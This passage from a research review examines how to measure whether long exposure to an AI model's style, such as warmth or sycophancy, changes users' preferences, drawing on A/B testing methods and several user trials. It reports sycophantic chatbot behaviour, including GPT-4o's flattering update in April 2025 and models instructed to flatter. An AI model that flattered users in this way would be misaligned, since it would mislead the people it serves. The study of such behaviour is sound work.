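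Both Google designs require a developer to plan for learning before the experiment begins. The difference-in-differences method that Sadeghi and colleagues developed at Microsoft needs no such planning, because it works on the results of an ordinary A/B test. A version for quick checks splits each person's time in the experiment into an earlier and a later half, so that people who joined late can be included.

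The method assumes that outside events, such as exam season, do not change how people respond to the treatment in particular. Sadeghi and colleagues think large distortions of this kind are rare, whereas Hohnhold and colleagues found that even small ones could outweigh the effects they were trying to measure. Both can be right, because Sadeghi's team at Microsoft studied effects that faded quickly and visibly, while Hohnhold's team at Google studied much subtler ones. The assumption looks risky for an assistant. Widespread news coverage of a flattering chatbot, as in April 2025, could make people more suspicious of warm answers without changing their view of terse ones. An analyst using difference-in-differences would then mistake that suspicion for something users had learned from the warm model.

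In another of Microsoft's examples, the treatment group saw a special page about an application's update the first time they opened the application after the update, while the control group saw the regular page. Both groups saw the regular page after that. The treatment group's views of the regular page were 5.1% lower than the control group's over the first three days, but only 1.2% lower in the third week, a difference that could have been chance. The method detected significant "user-learning" in the first week. But the special page appeared only once, so the effect would have faded even if users had learned nothing. Difference-in-differences uses a loose definition of learning because it detects only that an effect has changed, and the researcher has to work out whether the users or the system changed.

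Its main advantage is precision. Suppose an experimenter divides n users equally between k groups for the daily comparison, or between two groups for difference-in-differences. If σ² is the variance of one person's results in each period, and ρ is again the correlation between periods, the variances of the two estimates are

daily comparison: 2kσ²/n

difference-in-differences: 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n

With more than three groups, the second is always smaller if ρ is positive. In Sadeghi and colleagues' 14-day simulation, the true speed of learning was 0.333 a day. Difference-in-differences estimated 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The daily comparison estimated 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be useful. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend difference-in-differences as a routine check, followed by a longer experiment if it finds an effect. They recommend the more elaborate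 design when experimenters suspect seasonal effects.

Simionato and colleagues at Huawei improved the daily comparison by using more of the data. In their version, people start the treatment at different times and then stay on it. To estimate the effect of seven days' exposure, an analyst can compare people who started on day 0 with people starting on day 7, measuring both groups on day 7. Comparing people who started on day 3 with people starting on day 10, both measured on day 10, gives a second estimate of the same effect. The method averages all such estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that more precise estimates count for more.

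In 100 simulated tests, this multi-cohort method gave 95% confidence intervals with an average width of 0.38, compared with 0.76 for the daily comparison and 1.08 for difference-in-differences. The last two are in the opposite order from Microsoft's result because the Huawei team applied difference-in-differences only to people who started on the first day, which left small groups. The multi-cohort method predicted the long-run effect only slightly better, with an average error of 0.13 compared with 0.15 and 0.16. Its formula for the combined variance also gives somewhat too low a value, because it treats the separate estimates as independent although some of them involve the same people.

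The method works only if people who start on different days are alike. Simionato and colleagues ensured this by assigning start dates at random. A developer could not rely on sign-up dates, because early and late joiners differ, and would have to choose at random when each existing user moves to the new model.

Both teams tested their methods on simulated users who learn quickly. In the Microsoft simulation, users completed 99% of their learning within the two weeks simulated, and the Huawei simulations used learning speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 a day. Neither set of simulations shows that two weeks of data would be enough if tastes in AI answers change at 0.025 a day, or as slowly as LinkedIn members' response to ads.

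### When the system has adapted too

Even a long, well-randomised comparison can give the wrong answer if the system has been learning about its users. In an example from Munro and colleagues, people watch film A 5% of the time without the treatment and 20% with it, and film B 10% of the time either way. Suppose nobody's tastes change and the service learns from each person's history which film to offer.

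People who have had the treatment for months have watched film A more often, so the service offers them A and they watch it 20% of the time. People who receive the treatment for the first time today have histories in which film B did better, so the service offers them B and they watch it 10% of the time. The 10-point gap between long-exposed and newly exposed users is entirely a personalisation effect, because all users would respond to a given film in the same way, but an analyst would attribute it to user learning.

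Munro and colleagues used their causal model to show that personalisation biases the daily comparison, and they tested new designs in simulations. To remedy the bias, they propose intervening in the personalisation itself by freezing it, switching it, or clustering users.

An assistant's memory is the equivalent of the film service's records. After months of warm conversations with a long-exposed user, the assistant might have saved a note that she likes encouragement. If it uses that note on the day of measurement, she and a newly exposed user are effectively rating different assistants, even if both use the same model.

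The simplest remedy is to switch memory off for everyone while they give their ratings. The system then treats both groups alike, but people may mark down an assistant that seems to have forgotten them, and those with the most useful memories will lose the most. Freezing memory at the start of the experiment avoids this sudden loss but leaves people with an increasingly outdated assistant for months. A developer could combine the two by letting memory work normally during the exposure period, then temporarily restoring the copy saved on the first day, so that both groups have memories from before the treatment. Clustering would adapt the assistant to groups of similar people instead of individuals, so that long-exposed and newly exposed users in the same group received the same adaptation. This requires the largest change to the product and may make the assistant's answers less useful.

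Even with these measures, people who have used a warm assistant for months may write to it differently, perhaps saying more about their feelings, and may get warmer replies as a result. Showing both groups the same stored requests and answers removes this difference.

### Past model by present model

A gap between long-exposed and newly exposed users of a warm model can still have an uninteresting explanation. Months of use may have made people more generous raters in general, in which case they would also give higher ratings to a terse model. A two-by-two test checks this. The developer randomly gives people a warm or a terse model for several months, then randomly assigns each person to rate one of the two models. With memory switched off, the average ratings might be as follows (all figures are invented):

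| Model used for three months | Rating of the warm model | Rating of the terse model | Lead of the warm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 67 | 57 | 10 |
| Terse | 64 | 60 | 4 |

Everyone prefers the warm model, but people who have been using it prefer it by more. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two leads, which statisticians call an interaction:

(67 − 57) − (64 − 60) = 6 points

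If the warm model had also made its users rate everything 5 points higher, their ratings would have been 72 and 62. Comparing only the ratings of the warm model would then show a gap of 8 points instead of 3, but the interaction would still be 6. A positive interaction means that people favour the style they were given, a negative one means that they have tired of it, and zero means that past exposure did not affect their choice between the two styles, even if it changed how they rated both.

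The interaction doesn't show which group changed. The warm model may have created a taste for warmth, the terse model may have created a taste for brevity, or both may have happened. If the developer also measured everyone's preferences on the first day, it could see which group had changed, though something else might have changed both groups over the same months. The interaction may also reflect skill as well as taste.

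Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. If each person rates only one model, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the same sample. Asking each person to rate both models helps, because a person's general tendency to rate generously cancels out of the difference between their two ratings. Asking people to choose between a warm and a terse answer does much the same thing in one step, and the developer then only has to compare how often each group picks the warm answer.

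### What persisted on X

A large experiment on the social network X similarly combined past and present versions of a system, but people had chosen the past version themselves. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed, containing posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered these posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked 4,965 American users which feed they had been using. They then randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

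Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
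| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The table compares people who switched with those who stayed on the same kind of feed. All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The difference isn't due to a shortage of participants, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. The result helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers switched off the platforms' algorithms.

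The opinions may have persisted because people had changed their minds and no longer needed the algorithm to sustain their views. Or the algorithm may have led them to follow new accounts, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found direct evidence for the second explanation. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, while those who switched away from it did not significantly change whom they followed.

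The researchers also used a browser extension to record what participants would see on the chronological feed, whichever feed they had been assigned. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts on it from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those given the algorithm for seven weeks than for those who had stayed. The algorithm does not select posts for the chronological feed, so the difference came from the accounts participants had chosen to follow. This result is less certain than the main ones because only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study.

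Follow lists therefore carried at least part of the algorithm's influence. The experiment can't show how much also persisted in people's minds, because no one had their original follow list restored after the algorithm was switched on and then off. If opinions had drifted back after such a reset, that would have shown that the lists were sustaining them.

The effects may also be unequal simply because different kinds of people used each feed before the study. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% of participants used it, while the rest had actively chosen the other feed. The two groups differed in age, education and how often they used X. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could have affected both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a change. Randomly assigning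 the first feed as well as the second would have ruled out this explanation.

Users' saved instructions, chosen personalities and stored memories also persist when the model changes. Someone who told a warm assistant to "always be encouraging" may still receive encouragement after the developer moves everyone to a terser one. Once everyone has the same model, the developer could temporarily clear these settings for a random half of each group. If past users of the warm and terse models no longer differed once their settings were cleared, the settings had caused the difference; if they still differed, the people themselves had changed.

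## Controlled trials: repeated exposure to AI assistants

Controlled trials of assistants avoid the X experiment's main weakness because researchers randomly assign what each volunteer is exposed to. To measure an induced preference for a style of answer, researchers would have to give people that style for long enough to change their preferences, then ask everyone to choose between the same answers. In several trials published since late 2025, people were exposed to an assistant for days or weeks, but researchers asked them other questions afterwards.

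### A month with warmer and colder models

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying style alone. The researchers used Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B and trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so it joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and took a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. The trial used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

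A steering vector is harder for users to override than written instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the manner of the steered model but greatly changed the manner of models following written instructions. Steering within this range had little effect on most of 12 standard tests of ability and safety. However, the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial could not separate users' preference for warmth from their preference for agreement.

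Between April and June 2025, a total of 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the arms.

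The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, these trends add up to 3.2 and 3.6 points, which together explain almost the whole change. So about half of the narrowing came from people who found a cold model more engaging over time. A developer that followed only the users of its warm model would have missed their change in ratings.

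People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones, so the pleasure of the conversation faded but its perceived usefulness did not. Memory did not affect any of the three ratings, which suggests that the change came from the users rather than from the system adapting to them. Topics could also lose their appeal, as emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates at first but had no clear advantage over the whole month.

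Appeal peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.3.

The trial's main weakness as a test of induced taste is that each person rated only the model they had been using. On the last day, one group rated a warm model and another a cold one. If people judge a conversation against what they are used to, the two groups' ratings can converge even if exposure hasn't changed which of two answers anyone would choose.

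Kirk and colleagues already had better measures for this. In a preliminary study, 297 people talked to four strengths of the model side by side and ranked them by preference. Before the main trial, participants also rated how warm, sociable and human-like their ideal assistant would be. Repeating either measure after the four weeks could have shown whether a month with one style had changed people's preferences, but the paper describes collecting the ideal-assistant ratings only before treatment.

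### Liking an assistant less but wanting it more

Before and after the four-week trial, participants also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. After adjustment for their starting answers, people given warm versions ended 5.8 points higher than people given cold ones. Everyone answered the same question about AI in general, so this difference can't arise from the groups judging different models. This difference is the trial's best evidence of an induced preference, although for a way of using AI and not for a style of answer. Because every arm used AI, the result doesn't show how much the warm versions raised the wish for companionship and how much the cold ones lowered it.

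Demand therefore rose with exposure to warm models even as people enjoyed them less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction between liking and wanting in addiction research. To measure wanting, they asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster among people with warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may reflect participants' imminent loss of access more than steadily growing attachment.

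Across all arms, 45% of participants came to like and want their model more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. This second pattern was more common with warm versions, with one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

A field experiment found a similar split in what people did. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a platform that gave some users an assistant with a relational persona for 18 days. The persona increased total session time by 9.3% in the first six days but by only 2.6% in the last six. Over the same period, its effects on the number of sessions and the variety of uses grew. A developer looking only at session time could conclude that the persona's appeal was fading, even though the number of sessions would suggest it was growing.

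To test whether repetition mattered, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session with a model and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The warmth of that session had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship (a difference of 1.3 points). At the end of both trials, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session trial.

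These comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence than those within each one, because the researchers did not assign people to the trials at random. Even with random assignment, the groups would have differed in how often they answered questions, since the month-long group did so every weekday and the other group only twice.

### Choosing an AI or a person to talk to

People who want AI companionship are partly choosing between AI and other people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice directly in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Assignment was mostly random, but people who could not be matched with a human in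 time got the AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But judging by how many people had preferred each partner beforehand, most of the gap probably arose among those who had talked to a person.

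| Partner in the experiment | People | Preferred AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Talking to a stranger seems to have reduced demand for AI much more than talking to an AI increased it. One possible reason is that people found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected. The changes are approximate because the question before the conversation was about an experience the person had just recalled, while the question afterward was about a future one. The experiments show that a few minutes' experience can affect which partner people choose, but they provide little evidence that five minutes with an AI raised average demand for it.

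Participants rated AI chats above human ones only if they had asked for an AI. But when a language model scored the transcripts for empathy, the AI scored no higher with these participants than with those who had wanted a human. This matters for any trial that assigns assistants at random, because some participants will get a style they would never have picked and may rate it lower than its usual users do.

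The same paper reports a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, in which participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They also varied whether people typed or used one of two voices, a comparison the paper sets aside. Before and after the trial, participants marked which partners they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could mark more than one. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

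The rise occurred only where conversations could turn personal.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

The arms differed before anyone had followed the instructions. If each had about 330 people, chance would produce a gap as wide as that between 31.6% and 20.2% in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Attrition is a likely explanation. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and only 981 remained in the analysis, mainly because the researchers excluded people who missed daily tasks or surveys. People who dislike confiding in a machine may have been more likely to drop out if they were assigned to do so every day. Those left in the personal arm would then have been fonder of AI from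 the start.

Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, and the differences between topics remained. But the adjustment can't correct for people who left because of how the conversations affected them, and their leaving could make the rise look too large.

The trial also had no arm without AI, so it estimates the effect of talking to ChatGPT about personal matters compared with talking to it about other things, not the effect of using it at all. The topic arms also don't isolate the effect of answer style, because people who brought the model their problems probably got warmer answers but were also doing something different.

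### Repeated exposure or repeated questions

Answering the same questions repeatedly can change people's answers. They get used to the scale, remember what they said yesterday and start noticing things because they expect to be asked about them. This effect is mostly harmless when researchers compare arms that answered the same questionnaires equally often. For example, the narrowing gap between warm and cold models is hard to attribute to the daily ratings, because both groups gave them. Repeated questioning is a serious problem when the evidence is a trend over time that every arm shares.

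In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report trends of this kind. They analysed data from 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one arm, the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile written by Gemini 3.1 Pro from the person's answers to a long survey. In the control arm, it received no background information about the person.

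In all three arms, people's feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points over the five days. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalisation did not speed up the growth in perceived closeness, competence or usefulness. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalisation did.

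The trial supports the part of that conclusion about personalisation, because the researchers assigned personalisation at random. It can't establish that exposure was the cause, because everyone had the same number of conversations and answered the same daily questions. The topic also changed every day, ranging from what makes a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation. People may have felt closer to the chatbot on the fifth day because they had told it about something more personal.

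People's ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was did not change over the five days. This is evidence against repeated questionnaires having made people more generous in general. If they had, these ratings would probably have risen too, unless they were already near the top of the scale.

Another result is difficult to use because the wording of the question changed. After the trial, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. But the question before the trial was about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and the question afterwards was about the particular chatbot they had used. Someone could be wary of chatbots in general throughout the trial and still be comfortable with one they had come to know.

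The 28-day ChatGPT trial gives better evidence on whether answering survey questions changes preferences, although it was designed for another purpose. People in its non-personal arm used AI and answered surveys for four weeks, but their preference for AI on personal matters hardly changed. Being asked about the subject was therefore not enough to create a preference for AI, at least among people who completed that arm.

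Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a group that used no AI. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to this group or to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks and answered questions after each session. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it differed from the others in how often it was questioned as well as in its exposure to AI.

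Separating the effect of using the assistant from the effect of answering repeated questionnaires would require one group that answers all the questionnaires without using the assistant, and another that uses the assistant but answers questions only at the end. None of these trials had both groups.

### Novelty and first-time ratings

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overstate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run. In their trial, first-session ratings alone would have overstated the warm models' later advantage nearly threefold. Ratings from newly exposed groups in online experiments can be inflated in the same way, so they don't reflect only the users' own preferences.

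However, later ratings are not necessarily more accurate. By the twentieth session people knew the model better, but a month of use may also have changed their preferences. Later ratings are more relevant for predicting what daily users will enjoy, and first ratings for predicting what someone who asks a single question will. The choice is harder for a developer trying to measure users' own preferences, because first ratings reflect surprise and later ones reflect exposure.

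It's also unclear where the decline ends. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings, and at that pace the remaining 4 points would disappear after about 11 more sessions. The advantage could equally have levelled off at 3 points, or reversed.

Some ratings rose with use, including usefulness in the Google DeepMind trial and helpfulness in a 14-day test of PAIR, an emotional-support agent. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that PAIR's average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Meanwhile, participants' opening messages got about 3% shorter each day. In interviews reported in *PAIR* (2026), some participants said they had learned to get to the point, while another had lost interest after repetitive advice. One participant could not tell whether the system had improved or she had got better at using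 it, and the test had no comparison group that could distinguish between the two.

The trials found opposite trends in how understood users felt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling grew over three weeks among people using sycophantic or neutral models, while other ratings stayed level or dipped slightly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week on average. The studies used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference. A developer therefore can't correct for novelty by subtracting a standard amount from first-time ratings, since that could adjust them in the wrong direction.

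### Choosing between styles

In most of these trials, people either rated a conversation or chose between an AI and a person. Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between two answers to the same request. These three judgments can change independently. For example, after a month with a warm assistant, someone might find its conversations dull and prefer to take her problems to a friend, but still pick the warmer of two answers about a tax form.

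Two studies asked people to choose between styles after only brief use. In an experiment separate from their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most want to keep using, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They said it understood them best more often than they said its advice was more useful.

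Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a different result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. People found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The 1,510 US participants each made ten decisions, such as how much money to save or give away. They talked to the ordinary chatbot before some decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic before others. After each chat, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, knowing that the choice might count.

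These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one, whose responses had affirming language removed in a second step. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average commercial model, and they suggest that existing models may be close to the level people like best. Moderate warmth was also the most popular in the four-week trial. The difference in tasks could matter too, because people may want more reassurance about a troubled relationship than about a savings decision.

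Neither study can show whether people's liking for a given level of flattery was their own or induced by earlier AI use. Many participants had presumably used commercial assistants before, and the researchers did not control that use. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each person the two styles in random order, so their data could be used to test whether early sycophantic chats changed later choices. But the typical participant finished in an hour, so the test would cover only very short exposure.

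| Study | What the researchers randomised | Length of exposure | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Four weeks | The model they had; their wish for AI companionship |
| Shi and colleagues, experiments | AI or human partner | Five minutes | AI or a stranger for the next emotional talk |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Topic and voice | Four weeks | AI or people for personal issues |
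| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalisation | Five days | The chatbot they had |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Three weeks | The model they had; AI or close friends and family for advice |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice experiment | Order of three styles | One sitting | Which style to continue with |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Sycophancy of each chat | One sitting | The same chatbot again or a different one |

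No study in the table randomly assigned people an assistant style for weeks and then had them choose between styles, and no other published trial appears to have done so. The nearest precedent is the picture-guessing game of Yakura and colleagues, in which people later preferred the word their chatbot had used. That experiment had the right structure, but it tested single words and lasted minutes.

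Ibrahim and colleagues had one group of people use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model for three weeks, and had a separate group of 500 try all three unlabelled and choose between them. If the first group had then made the same unlabelled choice, any difference between those who had used different models would have measured how the earlier exposure shifted their preferences. Suppose 60% of those who had used the sycophantic model then picked the sycophantic model, compared with 50% of those who had used the neutral one. If attrition was similar in both groups, the earlier exposure would have raised preference for the sycophantic model by about 10 percentage points, relative to three weeks with the neutral model.

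## Exposure records and natural interruptions

Until someone runs such a trial, most evidence about long exposure to an assistant must come from people whose exposure nobody assigned. A developer can record what each person used and adjust for the reasons some people used the assistant more than others. The developer can also study events that change many people's exposure at once, such as an outage, a national ban or the retirement of a model.

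### What an exposure record needs

Because tenure is only a crude measure of exposure, a usable exposure history covers each conversation.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model version that wrote each answer | The name a user sees can hide a change of model |
| Settings, such as reasoning mode, personality and saved instructions | They change the style of the same model's answers |
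| What the assistant's memory contained | It helps separate personalisation from user learning |
| Experiment group and the probability of assignment to it | Analysts need the probability to weight users correctly |
| Days of use, number of messages and length of answers | They show how much exposure each person had |
| Use of other assistants, from a survey | The developer's own logs don't cover rivals |

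The model a user selects is not always the one that answers. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had chosen. Someone who always selected GPT-4o may therefore have had some of their most personal exchanges with a different model.

One model name can also cover several versions. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, and if a log records only that name, researchers can't tell who used the model during the few days in April 2025 when an update made it sycophantic. Wu adds that OpenAI has not released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o to outside developers, and that the most recent fixed copy is from November 2024. Researchers can't easily recreate a style that users got used to, so a developer should also store sample answers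 from every version.

The date of a conversation may not identify the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes asking Mistral's chatbot the same questions before and after the company moved the researchers' account to a new interface. The average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 to 90 characters, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Users would mainly have noticed a renamed option. Mistral moved accounts in phases, so two people asking the same question on the same day could have been using different versions of the chatbot.

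Assignment probabilities matter when a developer doesn't give everyone the same chance of receiving a version. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of paying and free users, and randomly gives a warm version to 50% of the paying users and 5% of the free ones. Paying users will make up 91% of the group with the warm version but only 34% of the group without it. An analyst who knows the probabilities can count each paying user with the warm version twice (1/0.5) and each free one 20 times (1/0.05), so that the group represents all users. The analyst can weight the other group in the same way.

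Privacy rules limit how many exposure records a developer can keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to delete or anonymise personal data they no longer need, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Many assistants also offer temporary chats that are not saved in a user's history.

Deleting records makes it harder to correct for attrition, because it removes the early ratings that would show how people who left differed from those who stayed. Before erasing a record, a developer can add its contents to anonymous totals, such as how many of the people who left each experiment group had preferred the warmer answer on their first day. This would show whether different kinds of people left each group, but nobody could link the totals to individuals' later answers.

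### Heavy use and assigned exposure

People choose how much to use an assistant, so even with a complete record, comparing heavy users with light ones has the same weakness as it did in Microsoft's homepage test. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in research on companion apps in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. If heavy users have worse mental health, the app may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it.

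Suppose half of an assistant's 1,000 users like its model in week 1 (all figures are invented). Of those who like it, 80% become heavy users, compared with 20% of the rest. Use has no effect on anyone's opinion. In week 2, 90% of those who liked the model in week 1 still like it, and 30% of the others now do, regardless of how much they have used it.

| Opinion in week 1 | Use | People | Like it in week 2 | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted number who like it |
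|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | Heavy | 400 | 360 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 450 |
| Did not | Heavy | 100 | 30 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Liked it | Light | 100 | 90 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 450 |
| Did not | Light | 400 | 120 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 150 |

In the unweighted data, 390 of 500 heavy users (78%) like the model, compared with 210 of 500 light users (42%). A developer could easily conclude that using the model had caused people to like it.

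The weights correct this error. Each person's weight is

weight = 1 / probability of the exposure they actually had, given their week-1 rating

People who disliked the model but used it heavily are rare, so each counts five times. After weighting, both groups contain equal numbers of people who did and did not like the model in week 1. In week 2, 60% of each group (600 out of 1,000) like it, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

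Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because a few people represent many. Here the 500 heavy users provide about as much information as 320 people with equal weights. If only 1% of those who disliked the model became heavy users, each would have a weight of 100, and a few unusual people could determine the result. If none did, weighting could not show how heavy use affects people who disliked the model.

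The problem grows when exposure continues for months, because liking a model leads to more use, which may lead to more liking. The analyst needs a probability for each week's level of use, and multiplies together the inverses of those probabilities to get each person's weight. Someone whose level of use had a 20% probability in each of four weeks would have a weight of 625. Comparing only people who like the model equally now would avoid such weights, but would hide part of any effect that earlier use had on their liking.

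### Checking for unrecorded causes

Like other statistical adjustments, weighting gives the right answer only if no unrecorded cause affects both people's exposure and their later ratings. In the example, heavy and light users differed only because of their week-1 ratings. In practice, a lonely winter might lead someone both to use an assistant more and to value warmth more. The assistant would have caused neither change, but an earlier rating would not show that.

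One partial check is to look for a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure goes with a larger change. If six months with a warm model creates a taste for warmth, one month should usually create a smaller one. But selection can produce the same pattern, as in the example, where liking rises with use even though use has no effect on it. A real effect may also level off early, or reverse as people tire of a style, so the lack of a steady rise does not rule out an effect.

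Another check is to compare users' ratings from before heavy use began. In the example, 80% of future heavy users already liked the model in week 1, compared with 20% of future light users. Heavy use could not have caused this earlier difference.

This test needs care when people choose their own exposure, because they go on to use what they already like. After weighting by the week-1 rating, the analyst should look at a rating that the weights did not use, such as one from the day of sign-up. If future heavy users gave higher sign-up ratings than other people with the same week-1 rating, something besides the week-1 rating affects who becomes a heavy user. The test is simpler when a developer moves accounts to a new model in phases. People due to move next month should rate the same answers this month in the same way as people due to move later, unless they are reacting to news of the change.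 Passing the test is reassuring, but it can't rule out a cause that appears only later.

### Treating the former system as a hidden cause

Developers may also have years of ratings with no usable exposure record. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, studied this problem in recommender systems. They treat the former recommender as a hidden cause of people's ratings, and use it to stand in for other hidden causes too. Their method first learns a compressed description of the influences on the ratings that contains as little information as possible about the individual user, and does the same for items. It then models a rating as

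observed score = user's preference + hidden influence on users + hidden influence on items

and uses the first term to make recommendations.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which 1,000 users had both rated items and said whether they truly liked them. People liked many of the items with low ratings. After training on the ratings, the method predicted the stated preferences better than eight alternatives.

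In another dataset, the method's top ten recommendations included 9.2% of the relevant items, compared with 6.6% for a model with no correction and 5.9% for a standard form of inverse-probability weighting, which adjusts for items' popularity. Weighting can therefore do worse than no correction if its probability estimates are poor.

The method assumes that the hidden influences are independent of users' own preferences. This is plausible for a promotion shown to everyone, but less so for an assistant that becomes warmer with people who already like warmth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is only partial, and that too strong a correction removes some of people's real preferences. The test measured users' tastes after the former recommender may already have changed them. It therefore shows that the method can recover present preferences from distorted ratings, but not that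 it can recover preferences free of the recommender's influence.

An AI developer with good exposure records could give its reward model each rater's exposure history as an additional input, rather than having to infer the hidden cause. It could then use the model to predict what the rater would choose if that history were set to a stated baseline. This prediction would still depend on the assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both exposure and ratings.

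### Losing access without choosing to

Interruptions can avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sudden loss of access is better evidence than gradual adoption. People who choose to adopt AI may be more skilled or motivated than others, and early adopters experience its effects for longer. A loss that hits everyone on the same day does not depend on these differences.

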